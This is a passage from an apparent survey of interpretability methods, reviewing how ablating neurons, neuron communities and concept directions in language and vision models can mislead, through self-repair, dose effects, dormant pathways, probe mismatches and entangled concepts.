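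Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, measured how often a learned direction matches a single neuron. They randomly sampled features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and compared each with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 percent of the sampled features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it could account for at most 9 percent of the feature's variance. In the matches they inspected, the neuron and the feature had almost nothing in common.

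This rules out a close match with one neuron, but not with a small group. The sum of 12 independent neurons with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.29 with each of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that small sets of neurons can explain a model's subject-verb agreement about as well as equally small sets of SAE features can.

### Single directions in 2018

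Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, defined a single direction as one unit or a combination of units, but ablated only units. The units were neurons in a small network that classified handwritten digits and channels in two convolutional networks that classified photographs. A channel is the set of outputs of one filter at every position in the image.

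The researchers set more and more units to zero, in random order, and plotted accuracy on the training data. Each curve started near 100 percent and ended at chance. A steep fall meant that the network depended heavily on the units that were zeroed first.

As neurons were ablated, networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs with correct labels, the five that generalised best tolerated ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a separate test of 96 training settings, the area under the curve of accuracy against neurons ablated had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images.

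Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter. The curves therefore describe the network as a whole. They don't show what any unit represents or whether a particular concept depends on it, which is what researchers want to learn from most later ablations of single directions.

The study also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. It measured this with

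selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for the others. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. Selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from ablation in the digit network (0.095) and a negative one in a photograph network (−0.428). Munigety's name features in GPT-2 later showed a similar pattern.

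The shape of an ablation curve also depends on the order in which neurons are removed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared two networks that had learned addition modulo 31, one with the computation concentrated in a few neurons and one with it spread out. The spread-out network's accuracy held up better when neurons were removed at random or starting with the largest output weights. When removal started with the smallest output weights, the concentrated network did better, staying above 90 percent accuracy until 62 percent of its neurons were gone, compared with 20 percent for the other. Both networks solved problems they hadn't been trained on, so depending on a few neurons doesn't necessarily mean that a network has memorised its data.

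### Searching for groups of neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, without deciding in advance what the neurons should do. For each of about 10 million prompts, they estimated every neuron's effect on the most likely next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that token's log-probability. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and divided the resulting graph into communities of at most 128 neurons.

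They then tested each community on new prompts, changing activations only at the last token. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. A community had to pass three tests in the same set of layers:

- Setting its neurons to zero must change the prediction (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero must roughly preserve the prediction (at most 0.2). The researchers spared 17 neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts.
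- Setting the community to zero as well must change the prediction (at least 0.7). Otherwise, a community could seem sufficient in layers that the prediction doesn't need.

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but it ranks "crucial" higher when these neurons are removed. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Removing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four of the spared neurons gave a median of 0.053.

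Removing every neuron in the six layers except the four spared ones gave a median of 3.15, lower than removing the six neurons alone. Some of the other neurons may favour different words and have more influence once the six neurons are gone.

### Six neurons that can replace each other

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They had already removed all the other MLP neurons in those layers except the four spared ones.

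| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other.

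Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities passed all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, and for at least 12 layers on 3.3 percent. Some of these passes are due to chance, because the researchers tried many communities and many sets of layers. In a smaller run, communities passed on 9.9 percent of prompts, compared with 2.9 percent after the researchers shuffled neurons between communities. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups, or on groups that the search missed. The search would also miss neurons that act earlier in the prompt, because it covered only the last token.

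### Neurons for language and reasoning

A group of neurons can be necessary for one task because it is necessary for every task. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested how far the damage from ablating neurons spreads across 46 tasks in four domains, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ slightly in a way that changes the answer, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. They then ablated the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) while the model did a different task. To ablate a neuron, they replaced its activation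 with its value from the other prompt in the pair.

On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percent when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 percent when they didn't.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
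| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The cross-domain ablations are a good control because they remove the same number of neurons, and those neurons are known to matter for something. Swapping in activations from the other prompt could exaggerate the damage by pushing the model towards the wrong answer, but setting the neurons to zero or to their average values gave similar results.

The 25.9 percent average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 pairs of tasks within a domain. Weighting the four domains equally would give 19 percent. Many tasks within a domain are also closely related. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. The neurons may therefore support these kinds of problem more than a whole domain. The small drop for social reasoning suggests that its tasks have less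 in common.

Shared vocabulary could also make tasks in a domain use the same neurons. Han and colleagues argue against this explanation using GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 uses different neurons for language than for the other domains, but it doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning.

### Necessary but not specific

How selective an ablation is depends on the size of the parts removed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared individual neurons with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks). They studied circuits, the sets of parts responsible for a behaviour, on six tasks in five models. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10 percent by estimated effect on at least half of the task's examples.

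| | Whole components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The component circuits were necessary for most tasks, since ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. But they weren't specific, because ablating the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so removing it disrupts many unrelated computations.

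The neuron circuits were much more specific, but most of the neurons selected for one example weren't selected for the next. The 3.9 percent that recurred still amounted to roughly a thousand neurons per example, and removing them badly hurt performance on most tasks. But on the task of choosing the right name, as in "Mary and Tom went to the park", ablating the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy.

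In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. The choice of neurons also depended on how Li and Subramani estimated each neuron's effect. For the same task, neuron circuits found by two different methods shared, on average, only 16 percent of their combined neurons. A null result from ablating one list of neurons may therefore reflect the selection method.

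Ablation can also show that a set of neurons is necessary without connecting it to any one behaviour. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) removed 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M, chosen because they closely match neurons in GPT-2. This made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text than removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers did. The researchers made five random draws for this comparison.

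### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues asked whether Llama-3-8B uses the same neurons for a sum written as symbols, as a word problem and as Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three.

The researchers replaced activations with their averages in two complementary tests. Removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the shared neurons in the late MLP blocks preserved almost all of that preference for addition and subtraction when the researchers considered the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format, but multiplication and division required more neurons. The shared neurons are therefore necessary and sufficient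 within those blocks, though the researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact.

The researchers also studied problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, at the last token of the prompt. This corrected more than 97 percent of the addition and subtraction failures and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplication failures, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

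Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the shared neurons having the wrong activations, not from the model using different neurons. The recovery rates after the transfer are weaker evidence for this than they seem. As in Tang and colleagues' experiment, the copied activations may already have contained the answer. A linear probe could read it from the residual stream in most cases by layer 19. Copying the answer would correct the output even if the two formats used different neurons to calculate it.

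The shared neurons may not play the same role in every format either. For example, some respond when the result is in a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder after division. The researchers sorted these patterns into families. Averaged over the four operations, only 31 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families in all three formats.

### Choosing a square in Sudoku

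Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found neurons with a much narrower function. They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles one move at a time, and searched the last MLP block for neurons that activate when a square has only one possible digit left. They found 91, one or two for each of the 81 squares.

To test them, the researchers used 1,000 positions in which two squares each had only one possible digit. They took the neurons for the square that the model was about to fill and replaced their activations with the average. The probability of that move fell by 0.59 on average. Its score (logit) fell by 11.4, while the score of the move in the other square rose slightly, by 0.66. Because both moves came from the same run, general damage to the model can't explain the difference.

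These neurons determine which square the model fills, but not the digit. Each one raises the scores of all nine digits in its square by nearly the same amount. Before the last MLP block, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.8 percent of these cases. Ablating the neurons therefore stops the move without removing the information about which digit belongs there.

### Comparing neurons with directions

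The Sudoku model also splits one computation between directions, which carry the constraints that rule digits out, and the neurons at the end, which select a square. Kniazev and Fijalkow found directions that represent whether a digit is already present in a given row, column or box. They took three of these components from the position after a move and inserted them into the position before it, so the model represented the digit as already present. At the most sensitive layer, the move's score fell by about 25, and the model almost always chose a different move.

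Two methods of finding neurons for addition in Llama largely agree. Feucht and colleagues, who found that the model uses base-10 addition for months and weekdays, identified the subspaces involved and chose 28 neurons in layer 18 whose value vectors align with them. Shilov and colleagues used a gradient method that doesn't rely on those subspaces. Their top 40 neurons for ordinary addition included 17 of the 28, and their top 40 for weekdays included 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had identified for that task. The layer has more than 14,000 neurons, so chance would give almost no overlap. The overlap doesn't show that ablating either set of neurons has the same effect.

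Most of the behaviours that researchers have weakened by deleting a direction still lack a comparison with neuron ablation. The neuron studies cover grammar, arithmetic, reasoning tasks and Sudoku, but not refusal, clarifying questions or giving in to pushback. The comparison would be especially useful for clarifying questions, because deleting the direction in Jalal-Kamali's experiment changed the wording of every answer, including those where the model hadn't asked a question. If a few neurons make the model ask these questions, ablating them might stop the behaviour with fewer side effects.

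A direct test would be to rank neurons by aᵢ(uᵢ·v), their contribution to the component along the direction v, and remove more and more of them on the same prompts. The direction's effect is concentrated if removing ten neurons does nearly as much as deleting the direction, and spread out if it takes thousands. If removing all the neurons that write along v still has less effect than deleting the direction, attention heads may be supplying the rest.

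Removing neurons in combination can also reveal several small mechanisms behind one behaviour, as it did for "an". Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may write along one or two shared directions in successive layers. If the six neurons do this, deleting their shared directions at every layer would remove all their contributions at once, and the behaviour would seem to depend on a single mechanism. Ablating the neurons one at a time would suggest that the behaviour depends on none of them.

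## How can an ablation result mislead?

An ablation gives a false negative when it has no visible effect even though the network uses what was ablated. This happens, for example, when only one of the six neurons that favour words starting with a vowel after "an" is ablated. In a false positive, the ablation changes the behaviour for a reason that has little to do with how the network normally produces it. Comparing the result with ablations of random directions doesn't always reveal either error.

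### Later layers can offset the loss

One cause of false negatives is self-repair, in which later parts of a network offset some of the effect of an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts.

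A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the score of the model's top word if nothing else changes. In one study, ablating a layer lowered that score by less than the layer's direct effect for most layers and prompts. The score should have fallen by at least that much, since later layers also lose any information they would have taken from the ablated layer.

For example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top word's score than before. Late MLP blocks, which often lower that score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

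An earlier study suggested that models learn such backups from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This version of Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

### Rescaling and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes ablating a head that had supported the right word even raised that word's score.

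Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Just before predicting a word, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S' and everything that remains counts for more. The word's score then changes by

(S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × change in the head's direct effect

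Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S' is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and rescaling raises that to 9.69. The score therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they describe this figure as rough.

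Ablation can also understate a head's effect, partly because some later neurons normally counteract the head. If a head adds 10 to a word's score and a later neuron subtracts 7 in response, the net contribution is 3. Removing the head also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the score falls by only 3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that did most to offset the loss of one head made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. Which neuron did this varied by prompt.

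A true backup can produce the same drop. Suppose the head adds 10, and another component adds nothing while the head is working but adds 7 once the head is removed. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 3. This badly understates the head's role, since the intact model gets all 10 from it. With the opposing neuron, 3 is the head's net contribution to the intact model's answer.

These experiments removed layers and heads, not concept directions. Self-repair can still occur when a direction is deleted at every layer, because later layers can compensate along other directions and normalisation still rescales what is left. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing outputs with zero, which changes the residual stream's length most, or keeping the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation.

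### Ablation as a dose

Partial removal can distinguish a backup from an opposing neuron, which ordinary ablation can't do because it tests only one level of removal. If the head's contribution falls from 10 to 5, a neuron that always subtracts 70 percent of it will subtract 3.5, and the net contribution will fall from 3 to 1.5. A backup that starts only when the head is completely gone would still add nothing.

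Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the intervention in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact they asserted.

Suppose a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a' on its partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a')/2 and the contrast is Δ = a' − a. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

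λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = −1 it takes its value on the paired statement, and at λ = 0 it takes the midpoint of the two. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement gives λ = −2, which is well past the value for the false statement.

Setting a neuron to zero also gives different doses for different pairs, so a researcher who does this throughout a dataset is running a different experiment on each pair. With activations of 4.5 and 3.5, for example, the midpoint is still 4 but the dose is −8. Setting the neuron to its dataset average instead gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can still be far from zero for pairs with a small contrast.

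Ahmad and colleagues first looked for neurons that support the model's verdict, and found one in Llama and two in each of the other models. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner input reduced the total margin between the right and wrong answers by 52.7 to 56.6 percent, and they conclude that the neurons carry more than half of the verdict. But this swap moves the dose from 1 to −1, twice as far as removing the contrast does. If the margin responds in proportion to the dose, removing the contrast by setting the neurons to their midpoints would reduce the margin by only about 26 to 28 percent.

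They then measured how later neurons and similar units responded. A unit's contribution E is how much of the margin disappears when it takes its value from the partner statement. A negative E means that the unit opposes the correct verdict. At doses between −1 and 1, most units roughly followed the line

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is its fixed response to the ablated neurons. For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 has a contribution of −2 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0, and 4 at a dose of −1. The unit hasn't started doing anything new, because γ is the same at every dose. But a researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the unit switch from opposing the verdict to supporting it, and might call this repair.

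Of the 81 later units that the ablated neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 percent of each unit's range. This is good evidence that the units respond gradually, and they are unlikely to be backups that switch on only after a complete loss.

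The slope also tended to be steeper when the direction a core neuron's weights write along more closely matched the directions a later unit's weights read from, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This match predicted the later unit's contribution in the intact model about as well, so the correlation isn't specific evidence for the response to ablation.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses checked. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30 percent measures a different quantity, so the two results don't contradict each other. The interventions also differ, since removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while giving a neuron another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

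Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair is the release of existing opposition. They support this well for one task, in which the model gives a true-or-false verdict in a single token. They chose the later units because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights among them may be unusual. On GPT-2's task of choosing the right name, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Another mechanism may explain the other three, and nobody has tested the law on longer answers.

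### Zero may not mean "absent"

A concept direction has the same problem as a neuron, because an activation's component along it can be nonzero when the concept is absent. For example, the component might average 6 on inputs with the concept and 2 on inputs without it. The table gives the dose from each possible replacement value, using these averages as a matched pair.

| Replacement value | Dose for an input with the concept | Dose for an input without it |
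|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary deletion) | −2 | 2 |
| 2 (average without the concept) | −1 | 1 |
| 4 (average of both groups) | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary deletion makes every input look more strongly "without the concept" than inputs that actually lack it. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, correct this by putting an average component back, as in the earlier formula, but they take it from the average activation without the concept, μ₀:

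h' = h − (h·v)v + (μ₀·v)v

In the example, this sets the component to 2. The correction is called affine because it includes a constant term.

Marshall and colleagues tested the correction on several models, including a version of RWKV, a recurrent language model. Ordinary ablation made this model write strings of digits and fragments of words, but with the correction it wrote coherent text.

Each edit sets the component along v to one fixed value for every activation, so both remove the same information from that layer. The nonsense must have come from the replacement value. Damage to an unrelated concept would be harder to notice than nonsense.

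The best replacement value depends on the question. Using the average over inputs without the concept tests what the model does when every input looks as if the concept were absent. The average over all inputs, with and without the concept, favours neither group, but it depends on how many of each the dataset contains. It also lies between the two groups, where there may be few real inputs.

### Activating a dormant pathway

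An intervention can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when a researcher replaces an activation's component along one direction with the component from another input.

A small example network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so it equals x. The first coordinate varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third normally carries x to the output.

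The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) lies halfway between the first two coordinates. Swapping the component along v from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if v stored x. But the third coordinate hasn't changed, and the second now has a value that no normal input would give it.

The general construction is

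v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

where the two directions are unit vectors at right angles. The disconnected direction differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The dormant direction affects the output but doesn't normally vary. Their sum has both properties that a swap needs, although neither direction has both.

The published argument is about swaps, but deletion can mislead in the same way. Deleting v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output becomes 0 for every other input too. This suggests that the network needs v, even though the third coordinate still contains x and the network normally ignores the first coordinate.

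Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real example in GPT-2's name task. They applied distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for the effect of swapping activations along it, to the hidden neurons of one MLP block. The search found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributed very little to the task. They argue that MLP neurons are prone to this problem because the block's output weights ignore many directions in the neurons' activations. They consider the residual stream less prone to it, and found a direction there that passed further tests of its role in the model.

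### The dispute over whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that a good method should find them.

They also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used. This test discards the part of a direction that the next set of weights ignores, then swaps the activation's component along what is left. If the effect is much smaller than with the full direction, the original direction counts as an illusion.

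Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third coordinate of the small network, which does carry x. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from an input of 5 into an input of 1 with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8, so the correct direction fails the test.

This result depends on not rescaling the shorter vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it returns the output to 5 and removes the discrepancy. Their objection still holds in another form. The misleading direction also gives an output of 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

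Their stronger objection is that, in GPT-2, swapping the component along the MLP direction gave the expected answer at most 4.2 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for a direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores, which can shrink a lot without changing the answer. The low success rate weakens the GPT-2 example but doesn't affect the mathematical construction.

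### How often do interventions use hidden pathways?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines the problem more broadly. It calls any part of a network a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects the behaviour after an intervention. But pushing an activation outside its normal range can be harmless, for example when the change does not affect what later layers compute.

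In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out which interventions use them. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal answers. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and check whether the intervention still worked.

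Liu and Chen used distributed alignment search on models with three kinds of planted pathway that drive some neurons beyond their normal range. When the models had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", the pathways supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of the successful swaps. On a grammar task, that share ranged from almost none to 76 percent. So optimising a direction for its effect can lead to a hidden pathway if there is one.

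In GPT-2, a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The swaps still succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time, so the search could find a direction that used the model's own mechanism.

Checking whether the edited activation looks unusual is not enough to catch a misleading result. On the pronoun task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than swaps that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

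For models without planted pathways, one test kept each later neuron within its normal range for the answer the model gave and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. Standard interventions, including swaps and adding a difference in means, depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range in at most 0.8 percent of successful cases.

This is reassuring only about pathways that the check can detect. In the models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94 percent of the wrong successes when the pathway pushed neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The experiments also didn't include deletion.

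Liu and Chen found one warning sign in an unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B. They prevented the search from using the strongest component of the model's activations and the direction the search had found earlier. On the grammar task, 49 of the 154 swaps that still succeeded depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The model has no planted pathway to switch off, so Liu and Chen can't confirm that these swaps used the wrong mechanism.

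### Probing one place and ablating another

Some misleading results come from errors in measurement. For example, a researcher may train a probe on one set of activations and then ablate the probe's direction in another. The code may run without an error, and the result can look like a normal null result.

Jiang gives an example from Mamba, a network in which each block returns its own output and a separate running total that doesn't yet include that output. The residual stream after the block is the sum of the two, so saving only the running total gives the stream from one block earlier. The resulting error was 31 percent of the stream vector's length in the middle of the network and more than 90 percent at either end.

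A similar problem affects Pythia models, because standard software returns the last activation after the final normalisation, while an ablation normally edits the output of the last block. Jiang avoided both errors by using the same code to read and edit the residual stream. A quick check is to measure the component again where the probe reads it, since it should be zero immediately after the ablation.

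The choice of layer to ablate can also be arbitrary. If the layer is chosen by probe accuracy and several layers tie with perfect accuracy, the selected layer may just be the first one in the list. Ablating the direction at another of the tied layers could do much more or much less damage.

### Directions with almost nothing to remove

An ablation can also fail because the activation hardly varies along the chosen direction. Standardising the coordinates before training a probe can cause this, because converting the probe's weights back to the original scale divides each one by its coordinate's standard deviation.

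Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and the probe gives them equal weight after standardisation. On the original scale, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the unit vector is about (0.01, 1). Ablating this direction removes almost all of the second coordinate and leaves the first nearly unchanged. This barely changes the activation, even though the probe relied equally on both coordinates.

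Jiang compares the variance along the probe direction with the variance along random directions, and treats a single-direction result as uninterpretable if the ratio is below 3. Most probe directions had tens of times as much variance as a random one, but for the fine-tuned Mamba-130M on parity, the ratio averaged only 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4.

To control more strictly for high variance, Jiang also ablated random directions whose variance was within 20 percent of the probe direction's. This lowered relative accuracy by at most 0.4 percent in each of 32 comparisons, so variance alone doesn't explain the larger losses from ablating probe directions.

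### Scoring an ablation with its own probe

Some experiments measure the effect of an ablation with the same probe that supplied the direction, as Sanghavi's study of depth in a vision transformer did. A linear probe estimates depth as w·h + b, where w is its weight vector, h is the network's activation and b is a constant. Deleting the direction of w makes w·h zero, so the probe's estimate becomes b for every part of every image. This would happen regardless of what the network represents or whether it uses depth.

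After ablation, the size of the error depends only on how far the probe's constant, b, is from the true depths. Ablation raised the average error from about 0.9 to 2.3 metres at layer 5, but only to 1.3 metres at layer 6. Sanghavi suggests that the network may spread depth over more directions at layer 6. A simpler explanation is that the probe's constant there was closer to typical depths. We can't tell from the error after ablation whether a network stores depth along one direction or many.

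Sanghavi acknowledges that the ablation removes the direction the probe reads, but gives two arguments against circularity, neither of which works. The first is that removing random directions barely affected the probe. But in 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's weight vector w, so removing it should hardly change w·h. The second is that the error grew smoothly as Sanghavi removed more of the component. But removing a fraction α gives an estimate of (1 − α)(w·h) + b, which changes gradually with α for any linear probe.

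### Directions that go out of date

A direction that is correct at one layer can be nearly useless at another. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, through 29 language models. At each layer, he calculated the difference in mean activations between sentences with and without the concept. He divided each model's layers into regions around the points where the two groups were most clearly separated.

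The concept's directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Estimation noise alone gave 0.970, so it doesn't explain the change. At a cosine of 0.285, deleting the earlier direction from the later layer's activations would leave 96 percent of the difference between the group means. A null result would then show only that the deleted direction no longer matched the concept's direction at the later layer.

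Ablation can be incomplete even when the direction comes from just one layer earlier. Henry compared the direction at the end of each region with the direction at the next layer and found an average cosine of 0.906. But in 45 percent of cases the region ended at the model's last layer, so Henry compared that layer's direction with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. Without those cases, the average was 0.828. At that value, deleting the earlier layer's direction would leave 56 percent of the difference between the means.

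In Henry's ablations, deleting a concept direction reduced the separation between the groups by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for random directions. This shows that the direction was specific to the concept, but a large part of the concept remained. No single layer or region accounted for all of a concept's separation, and a typical concept had about two regions per model.

The choice of control also changed Henry's conclusion about whether researchers should wait until a direction stops changing before ablating it. Waiting appeared to help, because ablating just after a region, where the direction seemed to have settled, worked better than ablating at the point of greatest separation in 341 of 493 comparisons. But those layers did better than others at a similar depth in only 263 of 493 cases, which is no better than chance, so the advantage came from ablating later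 in the network.

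## When does removing one concept damage another?

Deleting the direction for one concept often changes other concepts. Two concepts are entangled if nobody can remove or change one without changing the other. A side effect alone doesn't prove that two concepts are entangled, because a better-chosen direction might have removed the first without changing the second.

Removing one concept can damage another for at least four reasons. The two directions may not be at right angles. The concepts may occur together in the data used to find the directions, so that the estimate of one contains part of the other. The model may use both concepts to make the same decision. Or a later layer may combine them nonlinearly into something that depends on both. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, cleaner data can't separate two concepts that the model uses to make the same decision.

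### Directions that overlap

Suppose a network represents one concept along a = (1, 0) and another along b = (0.6, 0.8), like "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example. Removing a from the activation b leaves (0, 0.8), so a later layer that projects onto b gets 0.64 instead of 1, a loss of 36 percent. The fraction lost is the square of the cosine between the two directions, which is 0.6 here. With a cosine of 0.1, the loss would be only 1 percent.

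Removing the first concept weakens the second but leaves it readable. A refitted probe could detect the second concept perfectly if there were no noise. The network's later layers are not refitted, however, so the network's behaviour may still change.

For two subspaces, the calculation uses principal angles. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. The overlap of two k-dimensional subspaces is the mean squared cosine of these angles:

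overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap between the single directions a and b is 0.36. A floor and a wall share one line and are otherwise at right angles, so their angles are 0 and 90 degrees and their overlap is 0.5. The overlap is also the average share of squared length that a vector in one subspace loses when the other subspace is removed.

An oblique projection can avoid the loss. It subtracts a different multiple of a, turning (x, y) into (0.75y, y). This sends a to (0, 0) and leaves b unchanged at (0.6, 0.8). *LEACE* would make the same edit here if the two concepts varied independently and nothing else varied.

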